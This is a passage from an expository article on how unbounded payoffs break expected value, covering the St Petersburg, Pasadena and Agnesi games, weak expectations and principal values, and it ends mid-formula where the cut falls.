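# Expected value with unbounded payoffs: weak expectations, truncation and arguments about AI catastrophe

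## How unbounded payoffs break the expected value

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 with probability one half and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 5. The usual advice in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to take the option with the highest expected value. The sum always exists when a gamble has finitely many possible payoffs, but when there is no limit on the payoffs, it can be infinite, or it can be undefined because the total depends on the order in which one adds the terms.

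The infinite case dates to a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Philosophers have regularly discussed the undefined case since *Vexing expectations* (Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, 2004) described a coin-tossing game that has no expected value. Several proposals now exist for valuing, or at least ranking, such gambles, and they differ on what rational preference requires.

### Gambles, money and utility

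A gamble, sometimes called a prospect, is an option that yields outcomes of given value with given probabilities. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, write a gamble as a list of pairs, each consisting of a payoff and its probability. The payoffs are measured on an interval scale, so the difference between two outcomes can be meaningfully compared with the difference between two others. Vallentyne and Lauwers leave open whether the numbers measure a person's own good or moral value.

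Money is a poor scale for this purpose. In 1728, the mathematician Gabriel Cramer recast Nicolaus Bernoulli's problem as a coin game and remarked that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. He thought twenty million coins would give him no more pleasure than ten million. He also tried a milder assumption, that the value of a sum grows as its square root. On that assumption, his version of the game, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, is worth about as much as a sure 2.9 coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar solution in 1738, using a logarithm instead of the square root.

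Utility measures what an outcome is worth, rather than the number of coins it contains. The falling utility of extra money solves the original puzzle but not the general one, because whoever designs the game can raise the prizes to compensate, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. If utility is the square root of money, a prize of 4ⁿ coins has a utility of 2ⁿ, so the utilities grow as fast as the coins did in the original game. Only a ceiling on utility would prevent this, and whether there is one is disputed. Modern authors therefore tend to state payoffs directly in units of utility.

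### When the order of adding matters

The standard expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. It exists only if the terms give the same sum in every order. They do unless the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone add up to negative infinity, in which case the result depends on the order and the gamble has no standard expected value.

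Vallentyne and Lauwers illustrate the condition with three sets of numbers:

- The positive terms 1, 1/4, 1/16, … add up to 4/3 and the negative terms −1/2, −1/8, −1/32, … to −2/3. The whole set has the sum 2/3 in any order.
- The positive terms 1, 1/3, 1/5, … have an infinite total, and the only negative term is −1/2. The sum is infinite in any order.
- The positive terms are again 1, 1/3, 1/5, …, but the negative terms −1/2, −1/4, −1/6, … also have an infinite total. This set has no sum that is independent of order.

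If the losses have a finite total, they can lower the running total by at most that amount, whatever order the terms are added in. If the gains and losses both have infinite totals, the running total can rise or fall without limit, depending on the order. Some authors use a narrower definition, including Sprenger and Heesen (2011) in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, under which an expectation exists only when both totals are finite. This also excludes infinite expectations.

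### Three coin games and a continuous one

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player receives 2ⁿ.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/2ⁿ |
| Payoff | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2ⁿ |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every possible toss adds one unit to the expected value and there are no losses, so the standard expected value is infinite. Yet the player has a three-quarters chance of winning no more than 4, and every prize is finite. The game's expected value therefore exceeds any prize it can pay. The philosopher James Joyce called it absurd for a bettor who values wagers only as a means to a larger fortune to value the game this way. Hájek and Nover defended the infinite valuation in 2006, with an argument that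 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A version of the game that stops without a prize if heads has not come up by toss 10 is worth 10 units. A version that stops after toss 11 is worth 11, and so on. The full game is at least as good as each of these versions, so no finite price for it is too high.

The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced, uses the same coin, but the player receives 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n if n is even.

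| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/2ⁿ |
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 | (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ 2ⁿ/n |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | (−1)ⁿ⁻¹/n |

The sizes of the negative terms add up to half of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed one half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Each positive term is larger in size than the negative term paired with it, so the positive terms also have an infinite total. The Pasadena game is therefore a case of the third kind above and has no standard expected value.

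Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives running totals of 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78 and so on, which converge to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Adding the same terms, each once, in a different order can give a different limit.

| Pattern | The sum begins | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One positive term, then one negative | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Two positive terms, then one negative | 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … | 1.5 ln 2 ≈ 1.04 |
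| One positive term, then two negative | 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … | 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.35 |

With two positive terms for each negative one, the running total after each group of three is 0.83, 0.93, 0.96, and so on, approaching 1.04. The halved total can be checked by combining each positive term with the negative term right after it, so that 1 − 1/2 becomes 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 becomes 1/6, and so on. This leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original sum with every term halved. In general, a repeating pattern of p positive terms to q negative ones gives ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q).

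Irregular patterns can reach any total. To reach 2, we add positive terms until the running total passes 2, then add one negative term, and repeat. The first eight positive terms (1 to 1/15) give 2.02. The first negative term, −1/2, brings the total down to 1.52, and the next thirteen positive terms (up to 1/41) bring it above 2 again. We then add −1/4 and continue in the same way. The remaining positive terms always have an infinite sum, so the total can always climb back above the target, and every negative term is eventually used. Because the terms shrink towards zero, so do the overshoots and undershoots, and the total converges to 2. The same method works for −300 or a million, and a variant drives the total to plus or minus infinity. This is the rearrangement theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann. A sum that converges in one order but can reach any total when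 reordered is called conditionally convergent.

The rules of the Pasadena game do not seem to favour any one order for adding up the payoffs. Nover and Hájek imagine that the organisers write the payoff for each possible outcome on its own card, then drop the cards and pick them up in a different order, which leaves the game unchanged. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, replied that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order. Whether one order should be preferred remains in dispute.

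Baker also devised the alternating St Petersburg game, which has the same prizes as the St Petersburg game, except that the player loses the prize amount when n is odd. Even adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives no expected value for this game.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2ⁿ |
| Payoff | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 | (−1)ⁿ 2ⁿ |
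| Probability × payoff | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (−1)ⁿ |
| Running total | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 or 0 |

The running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Reordering the terms cannot make it converge to a finite number, because every term changes the total by 1. Taking two gains for each loss sends the total to plus infinity, and taking two losses for each gain sends it to minus infinity.

The Agnesi game shows that the same difficulty can arise without coins or a list of separate payoffs. In Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), the game can yield any real number v, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). This is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with half of its probability between −1 and 1. Because the payoffs are continuous, one integrates v times its density over all values of v instead of taking a sum. From 0 to a limit L, that integral is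 ln(1 + L²)/(2π), which is about 2.2 when L is a thousand and about 4.4 when L is a million. It grows very slowly but without bound, and the losses mirror the gains. Because the curve is symmetrical, one expects the answer to be zero, and it is zero if both limits of integration move outwards at the same pace. But if the upper limit is always twice as far from zero as the lower one, the integral approaches (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22.

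### Infinite, undefined, or finite and resting on long shots

When a gamble has an infinite expectation, as the St Petersburg game does, the rule of maximising expected value still ranks it above every gamble with a finite expectation. The objection is that this ranking is extreme. The rule fails only when comparing two gambles that both have infinite expectations. For example, adding one unit to every St Petersburg payoff surely makes the game better, but the expectation is infinite either way, so the rule can't rank the new game higher.

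When an expectation is undefined, as in Pasadena or Agnesi, the rule provides no guidance. Wilkinson observes that someone who relies on expected value alone cannot call Pasadena better than, worse than or exactly as good as any other option, or even as good as itself.

Other gambles have a finite expectation that comes almost entirely from improbable outcomes. If the St Petersburg game stops without a prize after toss 100, its standard expected value is exactly 100. Tosses 11 to 100 contribute 90 of those 100 units, though the chance that the game lasts beyond toss 10 is only 1 in 1,024. Someone who declines to pay 90 for a ticket is rejecting the rule that one should pay up to the expected value, not the arithmetic, since adding the terms in any order gives 100. A method that assigns a value to the Pasadena game would not resolve this objection.

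Dependence on order can also arise without any probabilities, as Peterson (2013) points out in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*. The paper's example is an act that is certain to produce a benefit of 1, a harm of 1/2, a benefit of 1/3, a harm of 1/4 and so on without end. The act's total value depends on the order in which these benefits and harms are added, as the expectation of the Pasadena game does with its terms. Peterson argues that many of the solutions proposed for the Pasadena game do not carry over to this case.

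### How the trouble spreads

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank has unlimited funds. Hájek and Michael Smithson answered in 2012 that even a small doubt about this brings the paradox back. If an agent gives any probability above zero to the offer being genuine, that probability times infinity is still infinity.

Undefined expectations carry over to mixtures in the same way. Suppose an option gives the Pasadena game with probability p and some other gamble with probability 1 − p. The positive terms of the Pasadena game have an infinite total, and they still do when each is multiplied by p, even if p is one in a trillion. The same is true of the negative terms. The other gamble pays out only when Pasadena does not, so its gains and losses add to these totals and cannot reduce them. The mixture's expectation is therefore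 undefined, even if the other gamble is the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expectation. By contrast, a gamble with a finite expectation contributes less to a mixture as its probability falls. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a gamble worth 100 adds almost nothing.

The consequences look absurd in simple cases. Suppose option A gives a one-in-a-million chance of Pasadena and otherwise a payoff of 1,000, while option B gives the same chance of Pasadena and otherwise nothing. Neither has a standard expected value, so comparing expectations cannot show that A is better. Two other principles imply that it is. Under independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Since 1,000 is better than nothing, A is better than B. Under stochastic dominance, one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of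 exceeding every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. A meets this condition because it has exactly the same chance as B of exceeding any level of 1,000 or more, and a far higher chance of exceeding lower levels such as 500.

However, stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of options unranked. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares the Pasadena game with a sure payoff of 100. The sure payoff is much more likely to exceed 50, but the Pasadena game has a chance of about 1 in 1,500 of exceeding 100, which the sure payoff cannot do. Neither option dominates the other, so stochastic dominance allows an agent to choose either, as does expected value.

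### Altadena, and what the axioms permit

Nover and Hájek paired Pasadena with a second game, Altadena, which pays one unit more in every state.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |

However the coin lands, the Altadena player ends up better off. But Altadena has no standard expected value either, so, as Wilkinson (2024) notes in *Flummoxing expectations*, expected utility theory cannot compare the two games.

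Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that the standard axioms of rational preference, such as independence, do not settle what the expected value formula leaves open. Any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with these axioms, and an agent may even value Pasadena above Altadena. So one cannot fill the gap by treating the axioms as the real theory and expected value as only a formula that theorists derive from them for ordinary gambles.

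An agent can value Pasadena at 50 without violating the axioms. The game is a half chance of 2 and a half chance of whatever follows a first toss of tails. The axioms require these values to be consistent, so 50 must equal 1 plus half the value of the remainder, which must therefore be worth 98. That remainder is a half chance of −2 and a half chance of a further remainder, which must be worth 198. The numbers grow, but no contradiction appears, because each remainder is another gamble without a standard expected value, and the axioms alone do not fix its value. For a related reason, the axioms do not require the agent to prefer Altadena, which pays one unit more than Pasadena in every outcome. If Pasadena had finitely many payoffs, one could raise them by one unit each, one at a time, and independence would make every step an improvement. But it has infinitely many, so no finite number of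 such steps turns it into Altadena.

In *Perplexing expectations* (2006), Hájek and Nover had already granted that the axioms leave the value of Pasadena indeterminate, and had suggested that further axioms might fix it. In *Complex Expectations* (2008), they treated Fine's result as a reductio of the standard theory, because the theory permits preferring a game that turns out worse in every state. The result shows only that the axioms are too weak, not that any of them is false, since they are equally consistent with ranking Altadena higher. The theory still needs an additional principle. In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Kenny Easwaran suggested that the long-run payout of repeated plays might constrain what a single play is worth.

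## Weak expected value: what long-run averages approach in probability

Suppose someone repeatedly plays the Pasadena game at 0.75 a ticket, slightly more than ln 2 (about 0.69). With enough plays, the probability that she ends up behind gets as close to 1 as anyone likes. At 0.65 a ticket, she will very probably end up ahead after enough plays. The dividing price is ln 2, even though the game has no standard expected value.

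In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran calls this dividing price the game's weak expectation. He tentatively proposes that it should guide an agent in a single play as well as in a long series. The proposal looks strongest when compared with an ordinary gamble, such as a ticket that pays 10 or nothing on a coin toss. Someone who buys many of these tickets will very probably end up behind at 5.10 each and ahead at 4.90 each. If that is a reason to value one ticket at 5, the same reason supports valuing one Pasadena game at ln 2.

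Vallentyne and Lauwers, who call the number the weak expected value, both adopt the proposal. Vallentyne finds it compelling in general, but Lauwers finds it compelling only for single-stage gambles. Others reject inferring the value of one play from the average over many. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of a single play.

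### Two laws of large numbers

Weak expected value is named after the weak law of large numbers, one of two theorems about a gamble's average payoff over many independent plays. Let A(N) be the average payoff after N plays, and suppose the gamble's expected value is a finite number v.

- Strong law: P(A(N) → v as N → ∞) = 1.
- Weak law: for every margin ε > 0, P(|A(N) − v| < ε) → 1 as N → ∞.

Under the strong law, the average over an infinite series of plays will, with probability 1, eventually come within any given margin of v and stay there. The weak law implies only that the average is very probably within the margin at any given late play. The series that are outside the margin at play 1,000,000 may not be the ones outside it at play 2,000,000, and a single series can leave the margin again and again.

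A number v is the strong expected value of a gamble if, with probability 1, the average payoff converges to v as the gamble is repeated. It is the weak expected value if, for any fixed margin, the probability that the average is within that margin of v approaches 1. A gamble has a finite strong expected value exactly when it has a finite standard one, and the two are equal. A gamble with no finite standard expected value, such as the Pasadena game, can still have a weak one. As Sprenger and Heesen report, Easwaran proved that the Pasadena game's average will, with probability 1, take both arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values as play goes on. He also proved that after any given large number of plays, the average is probably near ln 2.

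These two results are compatible because very large prizes keep occurring, but ever more rarely. To lift the average by 10 on its own, a prize on play N must exceed 10N. The chance of winning such a prize is about 2 percent between play 1,000 and play 1,000,000, about 3 percent between a million and a trillion, and close to 3 percent in each later stretch over which the number of plays is squared. So at any given late play, the average probably hasn't just jumped. But there are infinitely many of these stretches, and their outcomes are independent, so infinitely many such prizes will almost surely occur. After each one, the average drifts back towards ln 2 as later plays dilute the prize. Losses of the same size recur in the same way.

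### A test with two parts

Working out the distribution of A(N) directly is laborious. William Feller's 1971 textbook contains a theorem that requires only facts about a single play, and Geyer (2013), in *The Weak Law of Large Numbers*, restates it. Let X be the payoff of one play. The gamble has the finite weak expected value v if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The thin-tail condition: x · P(|X| > x) → 0 as x → ∞. The chance of a payoff larger in size than x must shrink faster than 1/x.
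2. The truncated expectation approaches v as the cutoff grows. This is the expected value after we set every payoff larger in size than the cutoff to zero.

*Lecture 15* (Zhou, 2022) proves that these conditions are enough by setting to zero any payoff larger in size than N, the number of plays. The chance that any of the N payoffs is that large is at most N · P(|X| > N), which goes to zero under the first condition, so for large N this truncation very probably changes nothing. The variance of the average truncated payoff is at most the mean of 2y · P(|X| > y) over all y from 0 to N. Since 2y · P(|X| > y) goes to zero as y grows, its mean goes to zero as N grows. The average therefore very probably lies close to the truncated expectation with cutoff N, which approaches v under the second condition.

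In the Pasadena game, for n of 2 or more, a payoff exceeds 2ⁿ/n in size only if the first n tosses all land tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The cutoff times this probability is 1/n. As the cutoff moves from one payoff size to the next, the product rises but stays below 2/(n + 1), so it still goes to zero as n grows. The payoffs never shrink in size from one toss to the next, so raising the cutoff adds the terms of the expectation in the order of the tosses.

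| Cutoff x | Tosses included | Chance of a larger payoff | x × that chance | Truncated expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8/3 | 1 to 3 | 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 102.4 | 1 to 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 52,428.8 | 1 to 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 2ⁿ/n | 1 to n | 1/2ⁿ | 1/n | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … ± 1/n |

The products go to zero and the truncated expectations go to ln 2, so Pasadena's weak expected value is ln 2. Altadena pays one unit more per play, so its weak expected value is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, and it ranks higher than Pasadena by this measure.

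Weak expectations also assign a value to gambles with a small chance of a Pasadena game. If a gamble gives Pasadena with probability p and otherwise a sure payoff of c, it passes both parts of the test, and its weak value is p ln 2 + (1 − p)c. With p at one in a million, the gamble is worth about 999.999 if c is 1,000 and less than a millionth if c is zero. Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that this removes a puzzle from Hájek and Smithson, in which someone must choose between pizza and Chinese food when each order carries some chance of a Pasadena game.

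The long run here is very long, however. In 52,429 plays, there is about a 5 percent chance that some single payoff is larger in size than 52,429, which would move the average by more than 1. The chance that a single payoff moves the average by that much first falls to 1 percent at about 10²⁸ plays. A buyer who overpays by only 0.06 a ticket would have to play far longer than that before she could be 99 percent sure of being behind.

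### St Petersburg, its alternating version and Agnesi

The St Petersburg game fails the thin-tail condition. The chance of winning more than 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so x times the chance of winning more than x is 1 when x equals a prize and rises towards 2 as x approaches the next prize. Prizes large enough to shift the average remain likely however long the series of plays. In 1,024 plays, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one prize of 2,048 or more, which would add at least 2 to the average. In 1,048,576 plays, the chance of a prize at least twice the number of plays is also 63 percent.

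The game's weak value is therefore infinite, like its standard expected value, because the average winnings per play grow past every bound. The total winnings after N plays, divided by N log₂ N, converge to 1 in probability, so the average is roughly log₂ N, or about 10 after a thousand plays, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion. N plays usually include games of up to about log₂ N tosses in roughly the expected proportions. Each of those lengths adds about one unit to the average, and doubling the number of plays adds one more length. Zhou suggests that 10 per play is arguably a fair price for someone who plans to play 1,000 times. But no fixed price is fair for every number of plays, because a buyer who pays it will very probably be ahead after enough of them.

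The estimate log₂ N is only a weak-law result. Gut notes in *The weak law of large numbers and the St. Petersburg game* that no strong law holds for this game. The distribution of the suitably scaled winnings also does not converge as N grows, although Anders Martin-Löf showed that it does when N runs through the powers of 2.

Baker's alternating St Petersburg game has payoffs of the same sizes, so it also fails the thin-tail condition. For any fixed multiple of N, the chance that N plays include a single gain larger than that multiple does not shrink to zero as N grows, and the same is true of a single loss. The average therefore does not tend to plus or minus infinity, and the game has no weak value, finite or infinite.

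The symmetrical Agnesi game passes one part of the test, since its truncated expectation is zero at every cutoff. But for large x, the chance of a payoff larger in size than x is about 2/(πx), so x times that chance approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, instead of zero. The average of any number of plays has the same distribution as a single play, so even after a billion plays it has a 50% chance of being more than 1 away from zero. The proof uses the characteristic function, the expected value of e^(itX) for each number t, which fully determines a distribution. For one Agnesi play it is e^(−|t|). To get the function for the average of N plays, we replace t with t/N and raise the result to the power N, which gives e^(−|t|) again.

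A gamble with a slightly thinner tail can have a weak expected value. Zhou describes another symmetrical gamble, in which the chance of a payoff larger in size than x is e/(x ln x) for x of at least e. Its expected gains and expected losses are both still infinite, so it has no standard expected value either. But x times the tail probability is e/ln x, which goes to zero as x grows, and the weak expected value is 0.

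Easwaran acknowledged that some gambles without a strong expectation also have no weak value. As Meacham points out in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Easwaran's later proposal, based on principal values, covers more of the gambles without a strong expectation than weak values do.

### Infinite values and intervals

Vallentyne and Lauwers extend the proposal in two directions. They first allow infinite weak values. A gamble has an infinite weak value if, for every number, the probability that the average payoff exceeds that number approaches 1. Negative infinity works the same way. Some gambles with no standard expected value now have an infinite weak value. One example is a version of the Pasadena game in which every gain is 1 percent larger and the losses stay the same. The tail is still thin, but the truncated expectation is now ln 2 plus 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …), which grows without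 limit, so the weak value is infinite.

This example also shows how sensitive the original game's value is to small changes in the gains. Raising them by 1 percent takes the value from 0.69 to infinity, and lowering them by 1 percent takes it to negative infinity. Yet the extra sum grows so slowly that the truncated expectation of the improved game does not reach 1 until the cutoff admits games of around 10²⁶ tosses. Over any number of plays that anyone could complete, the average would very probably stay far below the price of 100 that an infinite value supposedly justifies. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that people who reject infinite values for ordinary expectations will reject them here too.

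The second extension covers averages that stay within bounds but never converge. Vallentyne and Lauwers construct a gamble whose payoffs have the same sizes and probabilities as those in the Pasadena game but different signs. Each payoff after the first has the same sign as the previous one if that keeps the running total between 0 and 1, and the opposite sign otherwise.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
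|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | −8/3 | 4 | 32/5 | 32/3 | 128/7 | −32 |
| Running total of probability × payoff | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The total keeps rising and falling between values near 0 and 1, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges and the remaining terms are always enough for another crossing. The steps shrink, so the turning points get closer and closer to 0 and 1. Since the tail is thin, the average after N plays is very probably close to the truncated expectation with cutoff N, so the average moves back and forth across the same range.

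Vallentyne and Lauwers give this gamble the interval value [0, 1]. The lower end is the largest number for which the probability that the average exceeds any given smaller number approaches 1. The upper end is the smallest number for which the probability that the average stays under any given larger number approaches 1. Easwaran's reasoning still applies to prices outside the interval. Someone who pays 1.10 a play will very probably end up behind, and someone who receives 0.10 a play will very probably end up ahead. At a price of 0.50, the likely result depends on when play stops, however late that is.

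Every gamble has an interval value of this kind. The Pasadena game's is [ln 2, ln 2] and the St Petersburg game's is [∞, ∞], while the alternating St Petersburg and Agnesi games have [−∞, ∞]. One gamble is at least as valuable as another if the lower end of its interval is at least as high as the upper end of the other's. The intervals also limit how far apart two values can be. A gamble with the interval [4, 5] is between 1 and 3 units better than one with [2, 3]. Overlapping intervals such as [3, 10] and [4, 6] leave two gambles unranked, and a gamble with [−∞, ∞] cannot be ranked against any other. Vallentyne and Lauwers rank more pairs by applying weak values to the difference between the two options.

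### Why finite expectations stay the same

If a gamble has a finite standard expected value, its weak expected value is the same number. The proof starts with the sum of the absolute values of the gamble's payoffs, each weighted by its probability. This sum is finite, since otherwise the standard expected value would be infinite or undefined. Let T(x) be the part of the sum that comes from payoffs larger than x in absolute value. T(x) goes to zero as x grows, because the whole sum is finite.

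Both parts of Feller's test follow. Every payoff included in T(x) is larger in size than x, so x · P(|X| > x) is at most T(x) and also goes to zero. Setting those payoffs to zero changes the expected value by at most T(x), so the truncated expectation approaches the standard one.

Weak expected value therefore extends the standard theory but keeps all its finite valuations, however improbable the payoffs. The St Petersburg game that stops without a prize after toss 100 still has a value of 100. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion is still worth 1,000, although a series of 1,000 plays has a 99.9 percent chance of paying nothing. It takes about 400 million plays, including about 400 wins, before the average has a 95 percent chance of being within 10 percent of 1,000. The definition sets no limit on how many plays the average may need. Under both theories one such ticket is worth buying at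 900, so weak expected value does not help anyone who thinks that unreasonable.

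## Adding payoffs in order of size and cutting both tails

Feller's test for a weak expected value uses the truncated expectation to find the value. Raising the cutoff adds gains and losses together in order of absolute size. Vallentyne and Lauwers contrast this with Nover and Hájek's view that no order of adding is privileged. Vallentyne and Lauwers arrive at the order through long-run averages, while others defend an order without appealing to repeated play. If those others are right, a gamble such as Agnesi can have a value even though its average payoff over repeated plays never settles.

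### Which order, and why

Baker accepts that decision theory is sensitive to the order in which payoffs are added, but he thinks Nover and Hájek misdescribe the trouble with the Pasadena game. He argues that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the game rather than none. He thinks the real paradox is his alternating St Petersburg game, where restricting the order does not help.

Anyone who favours one order needs a reason for it. Pruss (2013), in *Infinite sums are not sums*, stresses that an infinite sum is really the limit of a sequence of running totals, and that using this limit requires a justification. Motion can supply one. If someone walks half a metre, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, each in half the time of the last, it is natural to assume that her position changes continuously, which puts her one metre away at the end. The possible payoffs of a gamble are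 not connected in this way, since only one of them will occur. Pruss therefore doubts that "adding" is the right word when a sum converges only conditionally and its terms have no order of their own.

The order of the tosses seems the natural order in which to add the Pasadena game's payoffs. In *Value without Absolute Convergence*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011) accept a version of this if the coin is tossed once a day and each payoff follows a second later, because the payoffs then have an order in time. But someone could also toss the coin now, again in half an hour, again fifteen minutes after that, and keep halving the interval. All the tosses would fit within an hour. If the organisers paid out an hour later, every possible payoff would fall at the same moment, so the payoffs would have no order in time.

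In *Orderly Expectations* (2014), Jeremy Gwiazda rejected the order of the game's mechanism and proposed adding the terms by increasing absolute value of the payoff. The mechanism's order is a poor guide because it can give different sums for two games with the same chance of each payoff. Suppose a machine replaces the coin. It first awards 2 with a chance of 1/2. Failing that, it awards 8/3 with a chance of 1/4, and failing that, −2 with a chance of 2/3. It continues with two gains for each loss, at chances that leave every payoff with its Pasadena probability. Adding the terms in the machine's order gives 1.5 ln 2, while the coin's order gives ln 2. Gwiazda's order depends only on the payoffs, so it gives ln 2 for both games.

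### One cutoff for gains and losses

Gwiazda's method needs a list of payoffs that starts with the smallest and works upwards, but many ordinary gambles have no such list. Suppose a gamble pays 1 + 1/2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its possible payoffs are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. Its standard expected value is 4/3, but it has no smallest payoff to start from. Ties cause another difficulty. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a symmetric St Petersburg game that pays 4 or −4 with probability 1/4 each, 8 or −8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 if one adds each gain just before the matching loss, and between −1 and 0 if one adds the loss first.

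Easwaran (2014), in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations*, modified the method by adding payoffs in bulk. One chooses a cutoff M, takes the truncated expectation, and lets M grow:

PV(X) = limit, as M → ∞, of the expected value of X with every payoff outside [−M, M] set to zero.

If this limit exists, it is the gamble's principal value. At each cutoff the remaining payoffs are bounded, so the truncated expectation exists and does not depend on the order in which the payoffs are added. In the gamble with payoffs just above 1, a cutoff of 1.5 includes every payoff, and the principal value is 4/3. In the symmetric St Petersburg game, 4 and −4 are included together, as are 8 and −8, so the truncated expectation is zero at every cutoff.

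The principal value keeps Feller's requirement that the truncated expectation approach a limit, but drops his thin-tail condition. Every gamble with a finite weak expected value therefore has an equal principal value. Agnesi and the symmetric St Petersburg game have no weak value, but both have a principal value of 0. The alternating St Petersburg game has no principal value because its truncated expectation never approaches a limit, although other methods value it at −1/2.

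The long-run argument of *Strong and weak expectations* does not carry over to this extension, so the value of 0 for Agnesi needs some other support. Someone who keeps overpaying for Pasadena will very probably end up behind, but someone who pays 0.10 a ticket for Agnesi has about a 53 percent chance of being behind after one play and about the same chance after a billion.

### Moving the zero

Payoffs on an interval scale have no natural zero or unit, so adding 1 to every payoff should add 1 to a gamble's value, and multiplying every payoff by 10 should multiply that value by 10.

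The principal value always passes the multiplication test. If every payoff is ten times as large, a cutoff of 10M includes exactly the outcomes that a cutoff of M included before. But the principal value can fail the addition test. Adding 1 to every payoff of the symmetric St Petersburg game gives 5 or −3, 9 or −7, 17 or −15, and so on. Each loss is then slightly smaller in size than the matching gain, so it enters the sum first.

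| Cutoff | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 31 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated expectation | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.88 | −0.09 | 0.94 |

As the cutoff grows, the truncated expectation keeps moving between values near 0 and values near 1, so the improved game has no principal value. The original game's value of 0 depended on where the zero of the scale was set.

Agnesi passes both tests. Shifting its payoffs by c has the same effect as sliding the window [−M, M] by c, which adds a strip of payoffs at one end and removes a strip at the other. A strip near M has payoffs of about M and a probability of about c/(πM²), so it contributes about c/(πM), which goes to zero as M grows.

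Lauwers and Vallentyne state the general condition. For any fixed width r, the total of size times probability, taken over all payoffs between x and x + r in size, must go to zero as x grows. The thin-tail condition implies this because the total is at most (x + r) · P(|X| > x), so the Pasadena game passes too. The symmetric St Petersburg game fails because each of its payoffs, however large, contributes 1 to the total.

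Lauwers and Vallentyne consider every window that grows equally in both directions around some centre, rather than fixing a zero. In their theory, a gamble has a definite value only if all the admissible windows give the same value. They illustrate this with a person who has always lived and always will. Suppose that each day up to some date is worth −1 to her and each later day is worth 1. A window centred on the last bad day always totals −1, one centred a day earlier totals −3, and other centres give other totals. They call the value of this life radically indeterminate. If the days are instead worth …, −1/6, −1/4, −1/2, 1, 1/3, 1/5, …, the total approaches ln 2 whatever the centre, because the values of distant days approach zero.

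### Cutting gains and losses at different points

The principal value is named after a method in calculus associated with Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The integral of 1/x from −1 to 1 has no ordinary value, because 1/x grows without limit near zero. Leaving out the stretch from −ε to ε and letting ε shrink gives 0. The lecture notes *Cauchy principal value integrals* show that leaving out the stretch from −2ε to ε gives ln 2 instead, and that other uneven cuts can give any real number.

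Uneven cuts have the same effect on Agnesi. If its losses are cut at −M and its gains at kM, the truncated expectation is

[ln(1 + k²M²) − ln(1 + M²)] / (2π),

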